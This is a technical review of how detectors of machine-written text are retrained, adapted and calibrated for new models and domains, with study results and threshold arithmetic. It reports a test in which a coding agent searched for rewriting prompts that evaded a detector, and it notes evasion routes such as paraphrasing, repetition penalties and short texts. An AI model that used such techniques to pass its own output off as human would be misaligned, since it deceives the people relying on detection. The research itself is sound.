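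The research organisation Epoch AI tested newer detector versions in June 2026, including Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero's model of 11 May. It collected 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 authors, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write new ones. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any human passage. When the models were given a short, plain prompt, Pangram caught all 297 machine passages and GPTZero caught all but two. When the prompt included five passages by an author and asked for the same style, Pangram missed 10% and GPTZero 11%. Among the scientific imitations, Pangram missed 25% and GPTZero 24%, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 written by Gemini.

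In the most recent test, in November 2026, Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, ran Pangram 4.1 on 24 existing benchmarks. It caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English human texts. Because the detectors might have been trained on those public benchmarks, the researchers added 200 stories published or generated after the detectors' training cutoffs, some of them by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on these stories than on the older fiction. This is good evidence that stories by the latest models can still be detected. It is weaker evidence for scientific abstracts, because all three detectors in Epoch AI's test did best on fiction and worst on science.

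### Costs and delays

Retraining a small detector takes little compute. Ren and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Generating the training data costs more at commercial scale. Emi and Spero say mirroring tens of millions of documents would be prohibitively expensive, which is one reason they mirror only a selection. Users pay for the upkeep. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, two to ten times the previous price, depending on the length of the document.

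At that price, checking Desai and colleagues' test documents cost $376 per thousand. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol who wrote them, with an ordinary prompt and no detector training, cost $27 per thousand and was about as accurate. An institution that uses this method has no detector to retrain, but it still needs to repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

Every update to a detector makes earlier tests less informative. The company withdrew all Pangram 3 versions on 30 September 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished testing one of them, so the miss rates they measured apply to a product that is no longer available. In the model card for version 3.3, the company also warns against relying on public benchmarks to measure current performance, since any developer can train on them once they are published.

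Updates can also change the verdict on an unchanged text. A bug fix released five days after version 3.3 altered up to 3% of that version's predictions. The same release slightly raised the FPR on human text that had gone through Google Translate. Such changes matter when institutions act on verdicts. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its 2026 tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. Institutions that do this should record which version produced each verdict.

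Retraining works worst against people trying to evade detection. Ren and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for a rewriting prompt that fooled their detector, then retrained the detector on the resulting text and let the agent try again. The agent needed more attempts in later rounds, but it kept succeeding. In the third round, the detector trained on text from all the earlier prompts caught 49.2% of text from the newest one.

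Even when nobody is trying to evade detection, a supervised detector always lags behind new models, because its developer needs text from a new model before training on it can begin. Ren and colleagues propose shortening this delay by adapting the detector to the unlabelled texts that people submit to it.

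## Remedies that need no labels from the new source

A developer can prepare for a new source without any labelled text from it. They can vary the training data, train for cues that several sources share, or use an untrained detector instead of a classifier. If unlabelled texts from the new source are already arriving, the detector can also adapt to those.

### More varied training data

Text from one generator can stand in for text from another if the two write alike. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested which ones do. They had 13 models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, continue the opening words of human news articles, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They then trained an ELECTRA detector on each model's text and tested it on all the others. For a detector trained on generator M and tested on generator N, they defined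 the loss as

Acc_N(D_N) − Acc_N(D_M),

where D_M is the detector trained on M's text and Acc_N is accuracy on N's text mixed with human text.

Detectors trained on text from a medium-sized model worked well on the larger model from the same family. The LLaMA-7B detector was 1.1 points more accurate on LLaMA-13B's news than the detector trained on LLaMA-13B. The GPT-3 detector lost 3.6 points on GPT-4's news and 1.5 points on its film reviews, but the GPT-4 detector lost about 5.5 points on GPT-3's text in both domains. Pu and colleagues suspect that smaller models make the same kinds of mistakes as larger ones, plus some others. A developer who can't afford much text from an expensive model can therefore try training the detector on text from a smaller, cheaper model in the same family.

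*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis from January 2026, also found that transfer between generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models is asymmetric. When a new model comes out, a detector trained on the vendor's older models may fail on it, even if a detector trained on the new model would work on the older ones.

No single detector covered all 13 models, so Pu and colleagues mixed the training data. The mixed detector averaged 88.0% accuracy on news, and 88.2% when they removed the largest model of each of four families, including GPT-4. But when they removed both GPT-3 and GPT-4, accuracy on GPT-4's news fell to 42.7%, which is worse than guessing, and accuracy on its film reviews fell from 94.4% to 62.8%. The training data still included GPT-1 and four sizes of GPT-2, so older models from the same vendor were not enough to prevent the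 drop. Removing both LLaMA models lowered accuracy on LLaMA's news by less than four points.

Variety therefore helps most when the collection happens to include a generator closely related to the new one. This explanation fits Nakajima and Mizuno's result for GPT-5, in which adding data from two more vendors barely raised detection.

Pu and colleagues also tried a majority vote among the 13 separate detectors, which worked much worse than mixing the training data. The vote was correct on only 50.6% of the GPT-4 news test, because most of the detectors had been trained on text from models unlike GPT-4.

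*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a much larger collection, followed a year later. It contains about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains, including recipes, poetry and book summaries, and counterparts generated by 11 models under four sampling settings. Edited versions of the generated texts bring the total to more than six million.

Classifiers trained on RAID can do very well on it. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) reports that the best team in a 2025 contest on RAID caught 97.7% of machine texts at a 5% FPR, using an encoder with only 82 million weights. But the contestants knew the test sources in advance. RAID's hidden test set is a tenth of the same collection, so its generators and domains also appear in the training data. The contest showed that one small classifier can learn many sources at once, but it did not test the classifier on a source outside the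 collection. RAID's public leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately for this reason.

Thorat and Caines tested several public detectors on a new dataset, DACTYL, which has text from 11 models in six domains. Most of its prompts included one or more human texts for the model to imitate, while RAID's prompts included none. Thorat and Caines scored the detectors by two-way partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve where the TPR is at least 50% and the FPR is at most 5%. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that catches fewer than half of the machine texts at a 5% FPR scores 0.

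Pangram scored 76. Desklib, a classifier trained on RAID, scored 66, and Fakespot, trained on 14 datasets including RAID, scored 61. Fakespot scored lower than Desklib despite its extra datasets, but Desklib's encoder is more than three times as large.

Training on DACTYL did not produce a general detector either. Thorat and Caines trained ten classifiers on it, and all had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on its main test set. They then tested the classifiers on MAGE and on AuTexTification, a collection of reviews and news, with the limits loosened to a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 30%. No classifier scored above 7.2 on MAGE or 2.4 on AuTexTification, even though DACTYL contains both reviews and news. Thorat and Caines suspect that training on imitations did not prepare the classifiers for text written without examples. AuTexTification's generators are also older, so the prompts may not fully explain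 the low scores.

Shen and colleagues pooled three benchmarks for training and tested on the fourth. Much of the performance loss often remained despite the extra data. The table compares the AUROC of the best pooled classifier with that of a classifier trained on the test benchmark's own data.

| Test benchmark | Trained on the other three | Trained on its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.997 | 1.000 |
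| MAGE | 0.610 | 0.982 |
| FAID | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| MIRAGE | 0.868 | 0.976 |

Pooling almost closed the gap for peer reviews, but most of the gap remained for MAGE. The best result in every row came from the larger RoBERTa, trained on a sample balanced across six broad kinds of writing. The smaller RoBERTa, trained with the same sampling, had AUROCs between 0.565 and 0.970, so part of the benefit came from the bigger encoder. Shen and colleagues report only AUROC for the pooled classifiers, whose TPR at a 1% FPR could be much lower.

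### Training for cues that several sources share

A developer can also change how the classifier learns from the data it has. Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that reads the same embedding as the first. The first predicts whether a text is human or machine-written, and the second predicts which generator or domain the text came from. Let E_label and E_source be their cross-entropies. The second classifier learns to lower E_source, while the encoder learns to lower

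E_label − λE_source,

where λ sets how strongly training discourages source information. The encoder therefore improves when it helps the first classifier and hinders the second. If this works, the embedding contains little information about the source, and the first classifier has to use cues that hold in all the training sources.

In contrastive training, the developer makes a slightly altered copy of each text, for example by swapping some words for synonyms, and trains the encoder to give the two similar embeddings and unrelated texts different ones. This makes the classifier less dependent on individual words. EAGLE, a framework that Bhattacharjee and colleagues published in 2024, combines domain-adversarial and contrastive training to detect text from unseen generators.

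These methods can remove only the differences that appear among the training sources, so a classifier may still rely on a cue that all the old generators share but a new one lacks. The shared cue may be typicality, in which case training for it would preserve the bias against formal prose. If one source contains mostly machine text, hiding the source also hides information about whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

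In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to separate general signs of machine writing from the traits of particular generators. They first compress each text into a representation that should keep only what detection needs. They then perturb this representation during training to weaken the remaining generator-specific information, and finally adapt it to distinguish human from machine text.

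In tests on MAGE with 20 generators in seven categories, the method's largest gains over the best earlier methods were 24.2% in accuracy and 26.2% in F1. Neither measure shows how many machine texts the detector would catch at a low FPR. Performance kept improving as training covered more kinds of generator, so the method does not replace varied training data.

#### Changing the training objective

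Cross-entropy scores each text separately. Thorat and Caines compared it with a loss that ranks machine texts against human ones and concentrates on the hardest cases. For a machine text with score s and a human text with score t, one common version of such a loss is

ℓ = max(0, 1 − (s − t))².

The loss is zero only when the machine text scores at least 1 higher. The losses for one machine text and all n human texts are then combined as

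λ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓ/λ)],

where a small λ gives most of the weight to the largest losses.

Suppose a machine text scores 0.9, nine human texts score 0.1 and one human text scores 0.95. The loss is 0.04 for each of the nine easy pairs and about 1.10 for the hard one. A simple average gives each pair a weight of 10%. With λ = 0.1, the hard pair gets more than 99.9%, so training works almost entirely on lowering the high-scoring human text's score relative to the machine text's. The method therefore targets the human texts that would become false positives at a strict threshold. The full version also gives extra weight to machine texts with low scores.

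Thorat and Caines tested this on a new collection of student essays in which learners of English wrote the human texts. A ModernBERT classifier trained with cross-entropy wrongly flagged 91.4% of the human essays at its best threshold. A DeBERTa classifier trained with the ranking loss flagged 0.66% of them and caught 84.2% of the machine essays. The paper presents the 50.6-point difference in macro-F1 as evidence for the new loss.

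But the two classifiers also use different encoders, and DeBERTa is almost three times as large as the other. The next table compares the losses separately for each encoder on the same essays, using two-way partial AUROC with a TPR of at least 40% and an FPR of at most 30%.

| Encoder | Cross-entropy | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-V3-large | 59.6 | 88.9 |
| ModernBERT-base | 27.3 | 49.6 |
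| distilRoBERTa-base | 39.4 | 30.8 |
| TinyBERT | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| BERT-tiny | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The ranking loss helped the two largest encoders considerably, made little difference to the two smallest and hurt distilRoBERTa. Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss. About one in five of DACTYL's training texts is machine-written, but the ranking-loss classifiers were trained on batches that were half machine text, and at a lower learning rate. For every encoder except DeBERTa, the ranking loss was also applied as extra training to a classifier already trained with cross-entropy. Classifiers trained with either loss failed on MAGE and AuTexTification.

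The DeBERTa classifier with the ranking loss also kept its false positives fairly low without a new threshold. A threshold that flagged 1% of DACTYL's human essays flagged 3.0% of the human essays in the new collection. For ModernBERT with cross-entropy, a threshold chosen the same way flagged 92.9% of them.

*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* also reports that focusing training and calibration on the highest-scoring human texts cut the FPR by up to a factor of four, from about 1% to 0.25%, while the detector still caught 90% of machine texts. The thesis nevertheless recommends continually recalibrating detectors and accounting for which models people use, rather than relying on one fixed detector for all models.

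### The record of untrained detectors

An untrained detector has no labelled training set, so it cannot pick up formatting, topic or length cues from one. Its developer chooses only the formula, the language models that supply the probabilities, and the threshold. But if a new generator's text is no more predictable than human writing, the detector has no examples to learn a different cue from.

Untrained detectors often transferred better than older trained ones to the models of 2023. Dugan and colleagues ran public detectors on RAID without retraining them, and set each threshold to flag 5% of human texts. The table gives the percentage of machine texts that each of four detectors caught.

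| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | MPT | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large trained on GPT-2 | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 52.6 | 56.7 |
| RoBERTa-base trained on ChatGPT | 36.7 | 66.1 | 30.0 | 17.8 | 44.8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 96.1 | 73.9 | 45.3 | 73.6 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 45.2 | 79.6 |

Binoculars did far better than the two RoBERTa classifiers on ChatGPT and GPT-4, but each classifier was trained on text from only one generator. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about classifiers trained on varied recent text. Originality.ai, a commercial detector, detected 85.0% of the machine text across all the models.

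The results also depended heavily on how the generator selected each token. On news, Binoculars detected every GPT-4 text generated by always taking the most likely next token, but only 0.1% of Mistral texts generated by random sampling with a repetition penalty. The penalty makes already used words less likely, so the text becomes less predictable.

Short text is another weakness. An average over the probabilities of only a few tokens is noisy. On DACTYL, Binoculars had a two-way partial AUROC, with the stricter limits, of 0 on tweets and product reviews and less than 30 on scientific abstracts. It beat Pangram on student essays, which are longer.

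Untrained detectors have mostly done poorly in tests on more recent models. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* compared Binoculars with RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers on several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and found that untrained detection fails on the newer ones. The supervised classifiers kept a high TPR on text like their training data. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also missed most of the machine-written abstracts.

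Ren and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT with three sets of scoring models, including the relatively recent Qwen2.5-7B. Fast-DetectGPT reliably detected whole abstracts by some generators, such as Llama 3.3, but worked poorly on single sentences. On GPT-5.5's abstracts, its AUROC was below 0.5, so it usually ranked human abstracts as more machine-like than GPT-5.5's.

The Waterloo thesis also found detectors with a high AUROC but a TPR near zero at a low FPR, and it warns that existing tests at low FPRs often use too few texts to be reliable. With 200 human texts, two unusual ones can change the threshold for a 1% FPR. Anyone using an untrained detector on text from recent models should therefore test it on a large sample of that text first.

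### Learning from unlabelled text

A university or publisher that receives text from a new model usually doesn't know which texts the model wrote. A detector can still make use of the texts by comparing them with writing of known origin.

ConDA (Bhattacharjee et al., 2023) trains a classifier on labelled text from an old source and an unlabelled mixture of human and machine text from a new one. Contrastive training and an adjustment to the embeddings make the classifier represent the two sources similarly, so that what it learns from the labelled texts also applies to the unlabelled ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the method for cases where the developer already knows about the target generator and can include its text in training.

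Ren and colleagues tested ConDA on mixtures that contained text from a new generator. It worked well on held-out text from that generator but poorly on text from generators absent from both the labelled and unlabelled data. The developer therefore has to repeat the adaptation for each new generator.

Ren and colleagues argue that detectors should do this continually, an approach known as test-time adaptation. Many people use the same few models, so their texts share habits that stand out only in a group, and test-time adaptation exploits these habits. Ren and colleagues cite two professors who asked students to admit to unauthorised use of language models. Unusually many of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". Its appearance in dozens of emails suggests a common source, though it would mean nothing in a single one.

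#### One labelled class and an unlabelled mixture

Their main method needs only known human texts and a batch of unlabelled texts that mixes human and machine writing. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning, where "positive" means the labelled class, here human. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the unlabelled ones.
2. Use its scores to estimate what share of the unlabelled texts is human.
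3. Set aside that share of the unlabelled texts, starting with the most human-like, and treat the rest as machine-written.
4. Retrain on the known human texts and the presumed machine texts, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose a journal has 1,000 old abstracts that people certainly wrote and 1,000 new submissions. Of the submissions, 600 are human and 400 come from a new model, but the journal doesn't know this. The first classifier sorts both sets into three bands:

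| Band | Known human | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Most human-like | 400 | 240 |
| Middle | 500 | 330 |
| Least human-like | 100 | 430 |

The method assumes that no machine text reaches the top band, so it counts all 240 submissions there as human. Since 40% of known human abstracts fall in that band, the estimated total is 240 / 0.4 = 600 human submissions. The journal sets aside the 600 most human-like submissions and treats the other 400, all from the bottom band, as machine-written.

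Some of these provisional labels are wrong. If 10% of human abstracts fall in the bottom band, about 60 of the submissions there are human. But the 100 known human abstracts in the same band are labeled correctly, so the next classifier learns from them that this kind of writing can be human. As the classifier improves, the scores of human and machine submissions move further apart and fewer labels are wrong.

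With unlimited data, the aim can be stated without bands. It is to find the classifier that labels the smallest share of the unlabelled texts "human" while still labelling every known human text "human". Human submissions resemble the known human texts, so the classifier must label them "human" too, and it can reduce the share only by labelling machine submissions "machine". In the example, the share reaches its minimum of 60% only when the classifier has identified all 400 machine texts.

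Ren and colleagues also built a version that adds labelled machine text from older generators. They expect this combination of strong supervised training and adaptation to work best in practice.

#### Results on new generators

They tested the method on single sentences from scientific abstracts rewritten by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each model, the adapted detectors caught about as many machine sentences as a detector trained on labelled text from that model, and sometimes more. Detectors trained on labelled text from other models often did much worse. Adaptation might therefore shorten delays like the one between GPT-5.4's release and Pangram's update.

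The results on RAID were similar. Among four older generators, supervised classifiers trained on one and tested on another caught 68% of the machine texts on average and 41% in the worst case. The adapted classifiers caught 97% to 99%. Both kinds of classifier correctly labelled roughly nine in ten human texts, so most of the gain came without more false positives. Adaptation brought no improvement when the supervised classifier's training data already included the generator.

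Ren and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout and did not report TPR at a 1% FPR. Whether adaptation helps as much at a strict threshold remains untested.

#### When the assumptions fail

The method works only if some classifier can separate human text from the new machine text. Suppose 40 of the machine submissions in the example had landed in the top band, bringing its total to 280. The journal would then estimate that 280 / 0.4 = 700 submissions were human, and would set aside at least 100 machine texts along with the human ones. The experiments so far suggest that classifiers can separate the two, but future models might write too much like people for that to remain true.

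The known human texts must also resemble the human texts in the batch. If they don't, the classifier can reduce the share of "human" labels by flagging unfamiliar human writing as machine text. This makes a new domain much harder to handle than a new generator.

Ren and colleagues' tests on RAID show how serious the problem is. For each of five pairs of domains, they trained on human texts from one and adapted to machine texts from the other. Adaptation raised AUROC from 0.61–0.80 to 0.86–0.97. But at a threshold of 0.5, the adapted classifiers still wrongly flagged 33% to 87% of human texts in the new domain, compared with 76% to 90% for the supervised classifiers, and the rate barely fell for two of the five pairs.

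This test was harder than most real uses because all the new-domain text in the unlabelled batch was machine-written, so the classifier could learn to treat the domain itself as a sign of machine writing. A real batch would include some human text from the new domain, but the classifier could still learn to flag that text as machine-written if the labelled human texts came only from the old domain.

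When human writing has changed, the developer can instead generate current machine text as the labelled class and rely on the unlabelled batch for current human writing. Ren and colleagues used this version to study drift in abstracts from 2010 to 2020. Its FPR stayed almost constant, at 9.8% for 2010 and 10.2% for 2020, while the supervised detector's nearly doubled. The FPR of a version that also used labelled human abstracts from 2010 rose from 8.9% to 14.1% over the same period, presumably because those abstracts became outdated.

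The reversed method had a lower FPR than the supervised detector but missed more machine text. The same reversal might help with a new domain, but Ren and colleagues tried it only on changes over time.

#### Batches in practice

Adaptation requires many texts that share a source. For each new model, Ren and colleagues drew the unlabelled training sentences from about 940 abstracts and their machine rewrites, and used further texts to estimate the share of human writing. A teacher with 30 essays has far less text, and less still from each source if the students used several models. A journal, a university or a detection company is more likely to have enough.

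The batch can be mostly human text. Ren and colleagues kept 5,000 human sentences in the unlabelled set and varied the number of machine sentences from 0 to 2,500. A relatively small number of machine sentences was enough to do much better than supervised detection. An adapted detector could also handle several generators at once, as long as the batch contained text from each.

Test-time training, introduced by Sun and colleagues in 2020, avoids retraining the whole detector for each batch. During the original training, the encoder learns two tasks, classifying texts and filling in missing words. When new texts arrive, the detector updates the encoder by training it on them using only the second task, which needs no labels. The part that turns embeddings into classifications stays fixed. Ren and colleagues updated their detector on as few as 64 sentences or two abstracts at a time. They tested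 this version only on text written to evade detection, where it adapted well, as did their main method.

Adaptation also makes verdicts harder to explain and reproduce. The result for one essay depends partly on the other texts in the batch, so an unchanged essay could pass in one term and be flagged in the next. To reproduce a disputed verdict, an institution would need to keep the adapted detector or the whole batch. Because nobody knows who wrote the unlabelled texts, the institution cannot use them to measure how many human writers the detector wrongly flags. That requires at least some texts from the new source that are known to be written by humans.

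## Collecting labelled examples and setting the threshold

A developer needs labelled texts from a new source to adapt the detector, set its threshold and check how many human texts it wrongly flags. Some few-shot methods need only about ten human and ten machine texts to adapt. Setting and checking a threshold for a 1% false positive rate takes hundreds more human texts.

### What goes into a support sample

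The human texts in a support sample should come from the target domain, but the machine texts can come from a stand-in for the generator of concern. Khan and Andrews (2026) take this approach in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, using 32 texts of each kind and testing on generators and types of editing that were absent from the sample. The human texts need to match the domain because detectors in a new domain mostly err by labelling human writing as machine-generated, and human texts from elsewhere reveal little about those errors.

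Machine texts are easy to collect if the developer can run the generator. Each should be a counterpart of a human text, generated with a prompt like those that real users type. If nobody knows which model people are using, a related model is the best substitute. Rivera Soto and colleagues' method uses only machine texts in its support sample, but it produces a similarity score, and a user still needs human texts to decide how high a score is suspicious.

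Texts written before ChatGPT's release are the safest to label as human. Shen and colleagues treat peer reviews as reliably human only up to 2022. A university may have old essays on file, but a course that began in 2024 has none from before ChatGPT. Recent web pages are a poor substitute. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) cites an estimate that about 35% of new websites published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

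Researchers may have to watch people write to be sure that new examples are human-written. For *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members write 50 stories in person from AI-generated outlines, because crowdworkers might have used a language model. This makes the labels trustworthy, but the participants may not write like the people whose text a detector will classify.

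Old published texts have a drawback too. *MAGE* warns that its human texts may have been in the language models' training data, so detectors may perform differently on new writing.

### How labels go wrong

Labels should come from knowing how each text was produced, because people cannot reliably label texts by reading them. For *MAGE*, three linguistics students judged a mixture of human and machine texts. They correctly identified 61% of the human texts and 48% of the machine texts, which is barely better than guessing. An instructor who builds a support sample from suspicious essays may therefore include honest students' work, and will tend to pick the most obvious machine texts, which may not represent the rest.

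Labelling texts with an existing detector copies that detector's mistakes. Rajendhran and colleagues trained on a million web documents labelled by Pangram, but they measured false positives on 10,000 documents from a collection that predates ChatGPT, because those were much more likely to be written by humans.

The developer must also decide how to label human writing that a language model has corrected. In one collection, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays that a model had given minor corrections. IdeaLens, which tries to detect whether a person or a model came up with the ideas, flagged 0.5%. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the institution allows.

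The harm from a wrong label depends on how the developer uses the text. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) at the highest score among 100 texts labelled human, but a machine wrote one of them. That text will probably have the highest score, so the threshold will be too high and the detector will miss more machine text. If the same text is instead in the set used to check the detector, it will look like a false positive and make the FPR seem higher than it is.

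### How many labels it took to move from physics to biomedicine

Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, ran an early study of how many labels a detector needs in a new domain. They imagined an adversary who generates fake abstracts, mostly biomedical, with a version of GPT-2 that the detector's developer cannot access. The developer trains the detector in three steps:

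1. Fine-tune another copy of GPT-2 on available abstracts, from biomedicine or physics, to serve as a stand-in generator.
2. Fine-tune RoBERTa on real abstracts from that field and the stand-in's output.
3. Fine-tune it again on a small set of labelled abstracts from the target, half of them human and half by the adversary's generator.

Without the third step, the larger RoBERTa reached at most 67% accuracy, even when the stand-in wrote biomedical abstracts. The next table shows its accuracy after training on 100 labelled abstracts from the target.

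| Texts used in step 2 | Biomedical stand-in | Physics stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 78% |
| 500 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 82% | 66% |

More stand-in data helped at first and then hurt, especially when it came from physics. After training on 10,000 physics texts, the detector had probably learned cues that 100 target labels could not correct. Further pretraining on scientific abstracts helped RoBERTa recover from training on stand-in data. That version reached 91% accuracy with 100 target labels after training on biomedical text, but needed 500 after training on physics or on a mixture of the two fields.

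A small labelled sample can also correct for a stand-in that generates text differently from the adversary's generator. In a second experiment, the adversary's generator wrote each paragraph as a continuation of the one before it. A detector trained on 10,000 texts was 93% accurate when the stand-in also continued paragraphs, and 83% when it wrote them from scratch. After training on 100 labelled paragraphs from the target, the first detector was 94% accurate and the second 93%.

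These label counts are a rough guide. With 1,000 biomedical texts in step 2, accuracy was 89% with 100 target labels but 75% with 500, so training on so few texts gave erratic results. Rodriguez and colleagues knew the correct labels because they had generated the machine texts themselves, and they acknowledge that a real expert could make mistakes. The adversary and the developer both used GPT-2 models of the same size, so the stand-in was unusually close to its target. An accuracy of 91% also does not show how many machine texts the detector would catch at a 1% FPR.

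### Moving only the threshold

A developer can sometimes use the labelled texts to adjust the threshold without changing the detector's weights. *MAGE* tested this on the Longformer detectors that had wrongly flagged 62% of human texts from unseen domains. The researchers took 0.1% of the training data from each held-out domain, only four texts in the case of the Reddit debating forum. They used these texts to adjust the thresholds of the ten detectors, each trained without one domain, and then applied the average threshold to every domain. The table shows the share of texts classified correctly before and after the adjustment.

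| Test | Human texts | Machine texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen domain | 38.1% → 82.9% | 98.8% → 80.5% | 68.4% → 81.8% |
| Unseen generator family | 83.3% → 86.1% | 89.9% → 89.2% | 86.6% → 87.6% |
| New domains and GPT-4 | 52.5% → 88.8% | 99.1% → 84.1% | 75.8% → 86.5% |
| New domains and GPT-4, paraphrased | 52.2% → 88.8% | 81.7% → 37.1% | 66.9% → 62.9% |

The new threshold helped most in unseen domains. There the detector still usually scored machine texts above human ones (an AUROC of 0.93), but its scores for both were too high. The new threshold helped little with unseen generators because the old one was already nearly right. Four texts alone did not produce the improvement, since the shared threshold also drew on labelled texts from the other nine domains.

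In the last test, GPT-3.5 paraphrased both human and machine texts, and the researchers counted every paraphrase as machine-written. AUROC fell to 0.75, which means the scores of human and machine texts overlapped heavily. With a higher threshold, the classifier labelled many human texts correctly but missed most of the machine ones.

A new threshold can nearly always lower the FPR, but the detector may then miss too much machine text. Even with an adjusted threshold, MAGE's detector wrongly flagged 17% of human texts from unseen domains. To reduce both kinds of error, a developer has to change the detector itself.

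Short texts present the same problem. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) set a separate threshold for each text length so that Binoculars would wrongly flag about 5% of human texts. It caught 59% of 200-token machine texts but only 11% of 10-token ones.

### Why ten human texts cannot set a 1% threshold

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among ten human texts. A new human text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in a ranking of all 11 texts by score, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above the threshold. The average false positive rate is therefore about 9%. The developer could set the threshold higher, but can't tell from the ten scores how much higher it should be.

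With m human texts, the same method gives an average FPR of 1 / (m + 1), so the developer needs at least 99 texts to reach an average of 1%. Even then, the FPR depends heavily on which texts are in the sample. Janga and Zhan simulated this by drawing 200 sets of human texts at each sample size and setting a 1% threshold on each set.

| Human texts used to set the threshold | Average FPR | Range covering 95% of draws |
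|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93% | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 500 | 1.05% | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 1.03% | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 1.00% | 0.64% to 1.37% |

These figures assume that the texts used to set the threshold resemble those the detector will judge. When Janga and Zhan set one threshold for a 5% false positive rate on a mixture of 50-token passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, a detector using a simple probability score wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

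Length has to match as well, because the average scores that many untrained detectors use are noisier for short texts. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, a threshold set for a 1% FPR on texts of n₀ tokens gives texts of n tokens an FPR of

1 − Φ(2.326 × √(n / n₀)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For texts a quarter as long, this is 1 − Φ(1.163), or about 12%. In practice, the typical score can change with length too. With a threshold set for a 5% FPR at 200 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29.4% of human texts with 10 tokens, while a plain log-probability score flagged 1.0%.

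### Separate texts for adapting, setting and checking

A detector usually gives lower scores to human texts it has trained on than to new ones. A threshold set on the support sample will therefore be too low, and the detector will wrongly flag more new human texts than intended. The developer should divide the labelled texts into three sets, for adapting the detector, setting the threshold and checking the result. A human text and its machine counterparts should stay in the same set, as they do in Janga and Zhan's experiments.

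Splitting a small sample leaves few texts for each use. Khan and Andrews train their classifiers on half of the labelled texts and use the other half to learn how to combine the classifiers' outputs. With 32 human texts, each half has 16. A threshold set at the highest of 16 human scores would have an average FPR of 1/17, or 5.9%.

The final check needs the most texts. Suppose the detector flags none of the n human texts in the check set. If its true FPR were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99ⁿ, and it would be lower still if the true FPR were higher. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below 1%, the developer needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

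0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The check therefore takes 299 human texts if the detector flags none of them, and 473 if it flags one. The developer learns very little from ten texts, because a detector that wrongly flags 10% of human texts has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of flagging none of the ten.

The minimum is 408 human texts: ten for adaptation, 99 for the threshold and 299 for the check. An institution that can accept an FPR of 5% needs only 19 for the threshold and 59 for the check, as long as none of the 59 is flagged.

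A detector with a true FPR just under 1% will usually fail the 299-text check. Even at a true FPR of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives. The developer should therefore aim for a lower FPR than they want to guarantee. Cui and colleagues set their thresholds for an FPR of 0.1% on 3,000 human texts, then checked those thresholds on 7,521 other human texts from eight kinds of writing. A detector passed if the 95% upper bound on its FPR was at most 1% for each kind and overall.

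The check set needs enough texts of every kind. RADAR wrongly flagged two of the 7,521 texts, but both were among the 521 reviews. This put the upper bound on its false-positive rate for reviews at 1.20%, so it failed the check. With only 521 reviews, there was no way to tell whether RADAR is unsafe for reviews or the two errors were due to chance.

### Thresholds set on the test texts

Many published results use the labels of the test texts to set the threshold. Shen and colleagues compute the TPR at 1% FPR by choosing, for each test domain, the threshold that catches the most machine texts while flagging at most 1% of the human ones. Each held-out MAGE domain has at most 500 human test texts. The support sample comes from separate texts, so the detector is not tested on texts it trained on.

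This is a fair way to compare how well detectors rank texts. But it assumes users have several hundred labelled human texts from the new domain, although the adaptation uses only ten. It also sets the threshold on the test texts to keep the FPR at or below 1%, so the result cannot show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept the FPR that low. Rivera Soto et al. and Khan and Andrews report partial AUROC up to a 1% FPR, which also measures ranking without choosing a threshold.

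Other researchers set the threshold in advance, as a user would have to. Rajendhran and colleagues set theirs using about 80,000 human-written web documents held out from training and testing, then applied the same threshold to other benchmarks. This gives a more realistic estimate of how the detector would perform in use, including any rise in the false positive rate on unfamiliar human writing.

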